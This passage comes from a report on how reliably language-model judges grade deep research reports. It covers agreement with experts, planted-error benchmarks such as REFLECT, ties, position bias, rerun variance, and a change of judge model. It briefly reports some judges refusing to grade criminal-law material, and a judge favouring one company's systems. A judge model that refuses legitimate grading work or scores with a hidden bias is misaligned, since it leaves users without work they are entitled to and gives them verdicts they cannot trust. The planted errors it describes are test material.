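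### How closely RACE matches experts

Du and colleagues tested RACE on the 50 Chinese tasks, using one report per task from each of four agents. Three experts scored the reports for each task. Four reports make six pairs, so the 50 tasks gave 300 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the report with the higher RACE score also had the higher average score from the experts. They also computed the correlation between the agents' average RACE scores and their average expert scores, with 100 as a perfect correlation.

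| Method | Agreement on pairs of reports | Correlation across the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.89% | 98.89 |
| RACE | 71.33% | 99.54 |
| RACE without the reference | 66.56% | 97.46 |
| RACE with the two reports in swapped positions | 69.56% | 97.20 |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.33% | 98.73 |
| RACE without any weights | 71.11% | 99.69 |
| Experts with one another | 68.44% | |

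RACE agreed with the experts 12 percentage points more often than the plain prompt. Most of the gain seems to come from the criteria, since RACE without the reference improves on the plain prompt by almost eight points. Adding the reference gains nearly five more. The weights make almost no difference, even though RACE sets them through repeated trials. Swapping the positions of the two reports lowers agreement by about two points, so their order affects some of the judge's verdicts.

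Part of the gap between RACE and the plain prompt may come from ties. A judge that gives each report a single overall score will often score two reports the same, which counts as a disagreement unless the experts also tied them. RACE combines many scores, so exact ties are unlikely.

Chen and colleagues later ran eight judges, most of them newer models, on the same 200 reports. With a plain prompt, the judges' accuracy on pairs ranged from 38% to 64%, with an average of 55%. Adding criteria to the prompt raised the average to 71% and almost eliminated the difference between weak and strong judges, which all scored between 69% and 72%. Criteria helped much less on a new set of 640 reports in Chinese and English, which kept their original tables, figures and layout. Average accuracy on that set rose only from 42% to 48%.

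RACE also agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with one another, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The difference of 2.9 points corresponds to about nine of the 300 pairs, which could be chance. If the 68.44% compares individual experts, agreement was easier for RACE, because the average of three experts' scores varies less than any one expert's scores. The experts also worked quickly. They spent about an hour and a half on each set of four reports, or 22 minutes per report, while Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes.

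*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports much higher agreement. Five people reviewed 254 of the judge's scores on individual criteria, along with its reasoning, and found the score reasonable in 97.5% of their verdicts. But accepting a score that comes with a plausible explanation is easier than reaching the same score independently. A reviewer could find both a 7 and an 8 reasonable, although the difference might decide which report wins.

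### Ranking agents and ranking reports

The correlations in the table look much more impressive than the agreement on pairs. Du and colleagues cite RACE's strong correlation with human scores (99.54) as a sign that it captures meaningful differences between agents. But the plain prompt has a correlation of 98.89 even though it agreed with the experts on only 59% of pairs, so RACE's high correlation is little evidence that it grades individual reports well.

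One reason is that the correlation uses only four points, one for each agent. Suppose experts give four agents average scores of 80, 79, 61 and 60, and a judge gives them 48, 49, 40 and 41. The judge has picked the wrong best and worst agents, but the correlation is still 0.98 because it scores the two clearly better agents above the other two. Scores in the original benchmark were split in a similar way. Gemini's and OpenAI's agents scored 48.88 and 46.98, while Perplexity's and Grok's scored 42.25 and 40.24.

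The other reason is averaging. If a judge identifies the better of two reports 59% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 87% chance of preferring the better agent's report on a majority of 50 tasks. Errors on single reports largely cancel out in the average, so the judge can be useful for choosing an agent. Averaging doesn't help Arden's council, which wants to know whether the one report it has is good.

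*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses a similar argument to defend LLM judges. Judges make most of their errors on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong choice has little effect on the overall ranking. Low agreement on pairs can therefore understate how well a judge ranks. One could test this on the RACE data by calculating agreement separately for close and distant pairs.

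Averaging helps only if the errors don't favour particular systems. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges regrade 4,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, each already decided by one user's vote. All five judges agreed poorly with the individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22. Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the votes. The nine systems form 36 pairs, and the table shows, for each of three judges, how many pairs the judge ordered differently from the users.

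| Judge | Kappa on single comparisons | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 |

Flash-Lite's results support Brocai and Becker's argument, since it ranked the systems well despite its low agreement on single comparisons. The argument doesn't hold for Luna, because it favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the users did, and more comparisons don't remove a preference like that. For 16 of the 23 pairs where users had a clear favourite, Luna didn't reliably identify that favourite even with the largest samples tested, which had up to 100 comparisons.

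Ranking several reports on one task is harder still. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on reports of similar length and quality, and found that comparing reports directly works better than scoring each one alone. GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 92% of the time, but put four reports in exactly the right order only 33% of the time, where guessing would give 4%. These results may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the correct answers came from RACE and a similar LLM-based method, and human reviewers removed only the cases where they completely disagreed.

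Agents of similar quality are hard to rank for the same reason. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that including systems of very different quality can raise a judge's correlation with human rankings even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. When Du and colleagues validated RACE, the best and worst of their four deep research agents were almost nine points apart. The top three systems on the September 2026 leaderboard were less than one point apart.

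## Do judges notice when a report is wrong?

A judge might prefer the same report as experts because the other one contains a false claim, or just because the other one is shorter, so agreement with experts doesn't show which faults the judge detected. A more direct test is to plant a known error in a copy of a sound report and have the judge score both versions. A judge that detects the error should score the damaged copy lower. The tester already knows which version is better, so experts don't need to compare them.

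Suppose someone corrects the Arden report to say that electric buses lose more range on the hill routes, then makes a copy with the hills and valleys swapped. If a judge gives both versions 8 out of 10, it has missed the error in the copy.

### Planting errors on purpose

Wang, He and colleagues built the REFLECT benchmark from 472 such pairs (*Time to REFLECT*, 2026). The error is in a final report in 200 pairs and in a trace in the other 272. A trace is the record of an agent's reasoning, its tool calls (such as searches) and their results. The reports and traces come from real agents, and some of the reports answer questions from DeepResearch Bench.

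The researchers first collected types of error from earlier studies and compared them with mistakes that agents make on their own. One agent's report on Canada's policy on autonomous weapons, for instance, started well but later broke down into strings of repeated words. For each pair, the researchers told a language model to rewrite one passage to contain one particular error, while keeping the text fluent and changing nothing else. Two people with graduate-level expertise in language processing checked that the error was in the edited version but not the original, and that the edit had caused no other major fault. They agreed closely (kappa 0.86). The original could still contain other errors, but both versions share them, so they don't bias the comparison.

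The table lists the seven types of report error, with an edit of each type from the benchmark.

| Error in the report | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 28 | An explanation of how an investment model works shrinks to a brief summary |
| Drift from the topic | 30 | A passage on how ready universities were for online teaching turns to software design |
| Unsupported citation | 26 | Two citation numbers swap places |
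| Missing evidence | 28 | A vague statement replaces a list of links between a UN water target and other goals |
| Fabrication | 29 | "Selenate", a selenium compound in fertiliser, becomes "selenite", a different compound |
| Poor expression | 30 | "A system … admits" becomes "a system … admit" |
| Incoherence | 29 | Advice on which of two traffic models to use, and when, becomes the exact opposite |

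These errors vary greatly in importance. Anyone planning delivery routes would want to know that the advice was backwards, but few people would lower a report's score for one missing "s".

The traces contain ten more types of error. In the 140 pairs about reasoning, the agent repeats searches without learning anything new (29 pairs), summarises its findings without identifying what is still missing (40), leaves out evidence it has found (36) or invents some (35). In one edited trace, the agent credits the US Congressional Budget Office with a made-up finding that over 60% of taxpayers miscalculate their marginal tax rate. In the 132 pairs about tool use, the agent picks the wrong tool (11), drops one of the user's constraints (11), enters a wrong name, number or date (28), gets irrelevant results (28), cites the wrong source (28) or states a fact that no tool returned (26).

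### How 14 judges did

In the main experiment, each judge read a whole report or trace and gave it marks on several dimensions, such as relevance and factual accuracy, without seeing the other version. The average of the marks was the score $S$. If $x_i$ is the original in pair $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the damaged copy, a judge's accuracy over $N$ pairs is

$$Acc = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x_i) > S(\tilde{x}_i)\right]$$

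The bracket counts 1 when the original has the strictly higher score and 0 otherwise. The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Reports | Reasoning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5 | 26.4 | 54.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5 | 45.7 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5 | 37.1 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 19.3 | 53.0 |
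| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5 | 24.1 | 28.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.5 | 15.0 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.0 | 25.0 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.5 | 32.6 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

No judge reached 55% in any column, and a judge that did well in one could do badly in another. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, came first on reports and tool use but only fifth on reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that training a model to work with tools may also make it a better judge. But the evidence for this is weak, because GPT-5.3-Codex beat the runner-up by only two pairs on reports and two on tool use.

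A model's general ability is also a poor predictor of how well it judges. GPT-5-mini did better on reports than GPT-5.4, a newer and larger model, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, did better than Claude Opus 4.7.

Some errors were much easier to detect than others. GPT-5.4 scored the original higher in 10 of the 11 pairs where the agent had picked the wrong tool. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best judge on the 54 pairs where the agent cited the wrong source or stated a fact that no tool had returned, but it scored the original higher in only 52% of them. This is worrying because traces include what the tools returned. Within the reports, GPT-5.3-Codex detected 55% of the incoherent passages and 52% of the errors involving facts, evidence and citations, but only 40% of the passages that were incomplete or off topic.

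### What a tie means

These figures look worse than tossing a coin, which would pick the original half the time. But 50% is not the chance level here, because a tie counts as a failure. Let $w$ be the share of pairs in which the original scores higher, $t$ the share of ties and $l$ the share in which the damaged copy scores higher, so that $w + t + l = 1$. REFLECT's accuracy is $w$. A judge that detects nothing should favour each version equally often, so $w = l$ and

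$$w = \frac{1 - t}{2}$$

If such a judge gives equal scores in 60% of the pairs, its accuracy will be 20%.

The same accuracy can therefore describe very different judges. Suppose two judges both get 38%. One ties on half the pairs and prefers the damaged copy in 12%, so when it doesn't tie, it is right about three times out of four. The other ties on 24% and prefers the damaged copy in 38%, so it hasn't detected anything. Wang, He and colleagues report only $w$, which can't distinguish these two judges. A judge that scored at random and never tied would get about 50% without detecting any errors, which is higher than any of the 14 judges scored on reports.

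Ties probably explain most of the failures. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 reasoning pairs. Random scores without ties would almost never produce that result, and there is no obvious reason why the model would prefer every damaged trace. It almost certainly gave both versions in a pair the same score nearly every time.

The scale makes ties more likely. In the prompt for whole traces, the judge gives four marks, each a whole number from 1 to 5. Their average moves in steps of 0.25, so an error lowers it only if the judge takes a full point off at least one mark. REFLECT's results are therefore good evidence that judges are insensitive to single errors, but weak evidence that they prefer damaged reports.

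The figures may also overstate how well judges notice flaws in some pairs. The edits that remove coverage or evidence often shorten the text, so a judge that favours longer reports would score the original higher without recognising what was missing. REFLECT also has no control like Arden's correct paraphrase. If judges also gave lower scores to passages that the same language model had rewritten without harming them, some of the successes in the table would be due to the model's style.

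### Judging one passage at a time

One wrong sentence is a small part of a 5,000-word report, so Wang, He and colleagues had four of the judges score individual report passages and trace steps, again on several dimensions.

| Judge | Whole report | Single passages | Whole reasoning trace | Single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% | 0.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
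| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% | 24.1% | 55.4% |

All four judges improved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24 percentage points on reports. Shorter text helped, but so did marking each dimension separately. When GPT-5.4 gave one overall mark instead, judging single passages raised its accuracy on reports only from 32.0% to 34.8%.

In practice, these gains would be harder to obtain. Nobody knows in advance which passage of a real report contains an error, so the judge would have to score every passage, which costs more. If the grader then averaged the marks, one low mark among 50 would barely change the result, much as one error barely changes a score for the whole report. Giving extra weight to the lowest marks would avoid this, but it would also increase the effect of any low mark the judge had mistakenly given to a sound passage.

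Some faults are easier to detect in the full text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at detecting drift from the topic when they read the whole report, and better at detecting shallow reflection when they read the whole trace. A paragraph on software design can look good on its own, even if the rest of the report is about how universities are run. Similarly, a judge that read only the paragraph with Arden's false conclusion about savings wouldn't see the purchase price two pages earlier.

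Incomplete coverage was easier to detect in single passages, probably because the researchers planted it by shortening an existing passage, so the loss was confined to that passage. The Arden report, by contrast, omits the grid company's letter because the agent never found it. To plant that omission, a tester would have to learn about the letter, add it to the original report and then delete it from the copy.

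Judges were most accurate when they saw both versions at once and wrote out their reasoning before choosing, though these settings were also more expensive. Seeing both versions makes the edit easier to find, but Arden's council has no sound copy to compare with its report. Accuracy fell when judges had to pick the original from among four to seven damaged copies, particularly with traces.

### Judging real long texts

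Unlike planted errors, which are isolated, the weaknesses of a real report can run through the whole text. Chen and colleagues used LongJudgeBench, the source of the electric-field example, to study whether judges recognise texts that are weaker in this way. Its 1,944 judging tasks use texts that average about 9,250 tokens, compared with an average below 450 in the seven earlier benchmarks they list. They tested eight judges with up to four kinds of prompt: a plain one, one with criteria, one with a reference text, and one with both. The table gives average accuracy over all judges and prompts.

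| Material | Judging tasks | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long solutions, checked for a correct final answer | 316 | 3,053 | 67.4% |
| Research reports from DeepResearch Bench | 200 | 18,013 | 64.6% |
| Creative writing | 526 | 3,509 | 57.8% |
| Surveys of scientific literature | 82 | 28,758 | 55.1% |
| Systematic reviews in medicine | 180 | 4,764 | 49.8% |
| New research reports with their original layout | 640 | 10,131 | 44.6% |

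The figure for surveys is the average of separate results for structure and content. Across all the material, the best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference text, averaged 67.4%. The mean of all 32 combinations was 56.4%.

Judges did best on the solutions, where they only had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Giving them the correct answer raised their accuracy on the solutions from 55% to 82%. A reference report can't do the same for an open-ended question, and references brought only limited gains on the new research reports.

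These figures also count a tie as wrong unless the experts tied the pair too. Refusals count as wrong (some judges rejected material about criminal law), as do failures because the text was too long for the model. Every judge's rankings of the new reports correlated positively with the experts' under every prompt, though only at 0.18 to 0.38, so the accuracy of 44.6% doesn't mean that judges ranked the reports backwards.

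With criteria in its prompt, GPT-5.2 ordered only 20% of the pairs of surveys correctly by content, and its rankings had a correlation of −0.34 with the experts'. Ties alone would push the correlation towards zero, not below it, so GPT-5.2 must often have preferred the surveys that experts ranked lower.

Disagreement among the human graders limits what a judge's accuracy can show. The experts for DeepResearch Bench often disagreed, so a judge can be marked wrong on a pair that split them. For the medical reviews, Chen and colleagues averaged the preferences of eight graduate students on each pair and treated even a tiny preference for one side as the correct answer.

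The experts were instructed to grade the new research reports on logical structure, presentation and bias, and did not check the facts exhaustively. A judge could match their grades perfectly and still miss that Arden's buses lose more range on the hills. LongJudgeBench is therefore better evidence of how well judges assess overall quality than of how well they detect false claims, for which REFLECT is more relevant.

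Longer texts were harder to judge for some kinds of material but not others. Chen and colleagues divided each kind into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges with plain prompts. Accuracy generally fell with length for the new reports, the surveys and the solutions. For DeepResearch Bench, it was highest in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer pieces of creative writing, and there was no clear pattern for the medical reviews.

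### Why judges miss errors

One cause is that fluent, detailed text can look like a good answer. The catalyst report that Qwen3-Max overrated explained at length how to set up fields in the chemistry program Gaussian and also covered VASP, another simulation program, but it barely addressed the user's problem.

Tables and numbers can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues found that judges often favoured dense data and overlooked whether it was correct or traceable. Still, only about 8% of the errors they classified came from mistaking organisation, length or formatting for quality. The most common problem was grading reports by criteria other than those that mattered for the task.

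Another cause is that errors affect the score less in long inputs, as REFLECT's results on single passages suggest. The judge may miss the error, or it may find it and decide that one wrong word in 5,000 doesn't justify a lower mark. Asking the judge to point to the faulty passages can show which happened, while a score alone can't. *JuICE* (2026) takes this approach with cultural and linguistic errors that people have marked in long answers. It cites earlier work in which models and people agreed only moderately on such markings, so judges probably miss some errors.

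Judges can also lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake. In another of LongJudgeBench's cases, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method of exchanging data between AI applications and tools that Anthropic had recently released. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly described a different method, the one Anthropic's Messages API uses to send a model's output piece by piece. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. Selenate and selenite are similarly easy to confuse, and a judge that can't tell them apart can't recognise the error when a report substitutes one for the other.

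Finally, the judge often doesn't have access to the sources. Its training data may include the fact that electric bus batteries tend to last about twelve years, but it can't check a report's claims against the battery maker's page.

### What better models could fix

Stronger models should reduce the first three problems. On REFLECT's reports, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 24.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.5%. Models newer than any in the two studies, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, already serve as judges elsewhere and may well detect more errors. The November 2026 study by Liu and colleagues is more recent, but its judges included the older GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show how the newest models perform.

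However, GPT-5.4 did worse on reports than GPT-5-mini, and more reasoning doesn't always help. When Chen and colleagues turned on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, its average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 52.5%, although it improved on the new research reports. If ties come from a coarse scale, a stronger model may detect an error and still give both versions a 4. A finer scale or a required list of errors would fix that more directly than a stronger model would.

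Training can give a model more knowledge of chemistry, but not of events after the training ended or facts missing from its training data. Streamable HTTP was new when the user asked about it. A later model may have learned about it in training and still be just as unreliable on something released a month ago.

A better model also can't check a citation against a page it hasn't seen. A judge that receives only the request $q$ and the report $r$ computes a score $S(q, r)$, which doesn't depend on the cited page $d$. If the battery maker's page did give a service life of twelve years, the citation in the Arden report would be correct, but the report's text would be the same, so the judge would have no basis for scoring it differently. A very capable judge might suspect that the page mentions only the warranty and lower the score, but then it would also lower the score when the citation was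 right.

This limit disappears if the judge is given the page or uses a search tool to open the link. The grid company's letter is harder to find because the report doesn't link to it. The judge would have to check the depot's connection without being prompted and then find the letter, which is the research the agent failed to do.

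## Does the same report get the same score twice?

A judge can give the same report different scores. If it gives the Arden report an 8 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday, at least one of those scores is wrong, however good the report is.

A report's score should stay the same if a grader runs the same judge again, swaps the order in which the judge sees two reports, rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, or replaces the judge with another capable model. In experiments, all four have changed verdicts, by amounts that depend heavily on the judge.

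### Why identical runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the pick. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the token with the highest raw score gets all the probability. Developers therefore usually set a judge's temperature to zero. They also fix the exact model version, so that an update can't change the scores. These steps remove most of the variation. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

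The remaining variation probably comes from the arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the additions. In some models, it can also change which parts of the network handle a token. These changes slightly shift the raw scores the model uses to choose its next token, which can swap "7" and "8" if they are almost tied. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

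Ayyagari (2026) treats these mechanisms as hypotheses in *Pinned and Still Unstable* because the experiments measured how often verdicts changed, not why. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, doesn't solve the problem either. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) fixed the seed and set the temperature to zero, but their judge's scores still varied.

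### How often verdicts change on a rerun

A September 2026 study by Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on the same chatbot answers. On one benchmark, Arena-Hard, a judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts there, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, changed 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and its changes were concentrated in certain comparisons. Where its verdict changed at all, it changed about 40% of the time.

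*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found a much higher rate. In October 2026, GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard. It judged each pair in both orders, and the average counted as a win, a loss or a tie. Yorke ran this three times on the same day with nothing changed. GPT-4.1 mini's total scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between two runs. The totals stayed close because these changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against it.

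The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable because Yorke's models were almost equally good, while Ayyagari's baseline was a 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models probably beat easily. Outcomes change more often when the comparison is close. When GPT-4.1 had no preference between two answers, a rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time, compared with about 5% when its preference was strongest.

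Small changes in the total score can still affect a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke's three identical runs would have put GPT-4.1 mini in 11th, 7th and 11th place among 28 models. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge put the same models at the top in all ten runs, but the two Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the pairs of runs.

Both studies tested chatbot answers, and there is less evidence on research reports. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* warns that unchanged content can receive different marks, but its tests of the system's components used one grade per report, so they don't measure the size of the effect. Scores for reports could be steadier than verdicts on chatbot answers, since methods like RACE average many marks and one changed mark has little effect. But the best agents write reports of similar quality,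 so many comparisons are close, which could make the results less steady. It would be risky to assume that either 5% or 21% applies to research reports.

### Swapping the order

Chen and colleagues swapped the order of long texts in LongJudgeBench and counted how often a judge changed its choice by picking the text in the same position both times.

| Judge | Creative writing | Systematic reviews in medicine |
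|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

GPT-4o mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs of creative writing samples. Random variation alone can't explain this, because tossing a coin would produce contradictions on only 50% of pairs. The model's choices depended more on the samples' positions than on their content.

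Swapping the order also means running the judge again, so some of the smaller figures may reflect random variation between runs. None of the figures cover deep research reports, which the judges in LongJudgeBench scored one at a time. The closest evidence for those reports is that RACE agreed with experts slightly less when the report and the reference changed places.

AI judges are often less consistent on harder comparisons. Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers shown to 16 judges. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench, so harder comparisons may be less of a problem for strong models.

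### Rewording the prompt

Yorke also tried eight versions of the judge's instructions. A rerun alone changes many outcomes, so the effect of switching between two versions is how many more outcomes changed than reruns of those versions would explain.

The smallest edit, a statement that the task was coding assistance, changed the outcome on 3.8 percentage points more of the prompts than reruns did. Most of this effect came from mathematics prompts, for which the statement was false. Telling the judge to put accuracy first had an effect of 6.7 points but moved the total by only half a point. This edit changed the meaning of the instructions as well as their wording, so some verdicts ought to differ.

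Asking for a verdict without any reasoning had the largest effect, though this change also removed some other instructions. Outcomes changed on 41.6% of prompts, 28.2 percentage points more than reruns would explain, and the total fell by 4.1 points. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

Yet this version was much steadier than the original, with only 5.6% of its outcomes changing on a rerun. Someone choosing a prompt by its consistency across reruns would pick it, even though it may be steadier partly because it declares more answers equal. In the tests with planted errors, judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing were among the most accurate.

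### Changing the judge

When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the total moved by 0.2 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed, about twice as many as on a rerun of GPT-4.1. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% of the outcomes and lowered the total by 4 points. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at a kappa of 0.76, with Claude at 0.55, and with Gemini at 0.44.

Conclusions that hold under one judge can also fail under another. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, most based on things like model generations or public leaderboards. Twelve held in every rerun of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held for every judge that tested them.

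Dalerci and colleagues found that three judges' scores for the same short German text varied two to four times as much, depending on the metric, as one judge's scores across ten runs. The judges disagreed partly because they applied different standards. GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful to its source unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. Both standards are defensible, and a more precise prompt might have led the judges to apply the same one.

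A small example with research reports comes from *Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination*, in which Liu, Bie and colleagues (2026) built a research agent around OmniChem, a small chemistry model. Three judges gave scores out of 100 to the agent's report on deep-blue light-emitting materials and to reports from two commercial agents.

| Report from | Judge: o3 | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 |
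|---|---|---|---|
| OmniChem's agent | 81 | 95 | 81 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 92 | 99 | 97 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 90 | 98 | 100 |

With a pass mark of 90, the choice of judge would decide whether OmniChem's report passed. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave it 81 overall, but for accuracy o3 gave it 22 out of 25 and DeepSeek-R1 gave it 18, while Gemini gave it full marks. All three judges ranked this report last, but DeepSeek-R1 put the other two in the opposite order from o3 and Gemini. Each judge scored only three reports, once each, so some of these differences could be no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same judge.

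### The new judge at DeepResearch Bench

A benchmark can't keep the same judge forever if the judge is a commercial model. In May 2026, Du and colleagues announced that GPT-5.5 would replace Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to retire in June. They had tested three candidates on their 200 expert-graded reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.0% of the 300 pairs of reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.0%. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is five pairs, which could easily be chance.

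Du and colleagues also changed how the software cleans very long reports before grading. A difference between an old and a new score could therefore come from the judge, the cleaning or noise. They put the old and new scores on separate leaderboards and regraded the agents from their original study. Other developers had to resubmit their systems.

| Agent | Score in the original study | Score with GPT-5.5 | Change |
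|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48.88 | 49.98 | +1.10 |
| OpenAI | 46.98 | 47.84 | +0.86 |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | 43.05 | +0.80 |
| Grok | 40.24 | 41.22 | +0.98 |

The four agents rank in the same order, and every score rose by about a point. Adding a point to old scores might not work for stronger agents, because these four all score 50 or less and the shift could be different above that. The change of judge may not explain the whole rise. Du and colleagues had already updated their grading software in July 2025, and *FS-Researcher*, which came out three months before the switch, reported a score of 49.71 for Google's agent.

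Comparing the top scores directly would be misleading. In April 2026, DeepResearch Bench listed Grep.ai Deep Research in second place with 56.09. In September, the best score under GPT-5.5 was 55.99. The lower score doesn't show that the best agents got worse, because the judges were different and Grep.ai's agent is missing from the September list. To compare the two scales properly, someone would have to grade the same reports from strong agents with both judges.

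### When a one-point lead is too small

Suppose two agents each write a report on the same 100 tasks, and the first agent's average score is one point higher. On each task, subtract the second agent's score from the first's. If these paired differences have a mean of $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation of $s$ over $n$ tasks, the 95% interval for the true lead is approximately

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96 \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

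With an invented but plausible $s$ of 8 points, the margin is 1.96 × 8/10, or about 1.6 points, so the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6. The first agent is still more likely to be better, but the data don't rule out that the second is slightly better.

Real leads are often smaller. LongCat's agent scored 55.25 on DeepResearch Bench and ChatGPT's scored 54.95. LongCat's developers don't present this 0.3-point lead as statistically significant. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 8 here too, reducing the margin of error to 0.3 points would take about 2,700 tasks.

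The standard deviation has several sources. One agent may be better at some tasks and worse at others, each agent would write a different report if it tried again, and the judge's scoring is noisy. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, or 16 of the total variance of 64. Averaging five runs of the judge would reduce the 16 to 3.2, but the margin would only shrink from 1.6 to 1.4. Doubling the number of tasks instead would shrink it to 1.1.

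Ayyagari's results fit this pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine gaps between models ranked next to each other were too small to resolve, mainly because the benchmarks had too few prompts.

Repeating the judgement helps much more when there is only one report. Averaging five runs would cut the judge's noise on a single task from 4 points to 1.8. Arden's council has a single report, so it would benefit from repeated runs.

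### Steady but biased

As GPT-6 Luna's preference for Anthropic's chatbots showed, averaging reduces noise but not bias.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that a judge can be consistent from run to run and still be biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the judges they reran, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts in every run. It also had the largest position bias. They measured this bias by showing every pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. Qwen's bias was 0.192, so the first answer won either about 69% of the time or about 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also consistent but biased, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was only 0.002.

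A rerun test alone would therefore have ranked Qwen first. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature zero, with the answers shown in both orders and the provider's cache turned off so that it can't return a stored answer. They also advise testing the judge on two different benchmarks, because a judge that matches people's preferences may be poor at recognising correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench.

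### Repeats, swaps and panels

Repeating the judgement is affordable for most benchmarks. At the $0.13 per report that Du and colleagues originally paid, five runs over 100 reports would cost $65. Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times and publishing an interval for the share of verdicts that change. Most clear verdicts don't change, so a grader could judge every pair twice and use the remaining runs on the pairs that came out close.

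Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for one position, but it doubles the number of judgements. It also leaves no clear preference when the two verdicts contradict each other. GPT-4o mini's verdicts did so on 78.7% of the creative-writing pairs, so averaging would give a clear preference on at most about a fifth of them.

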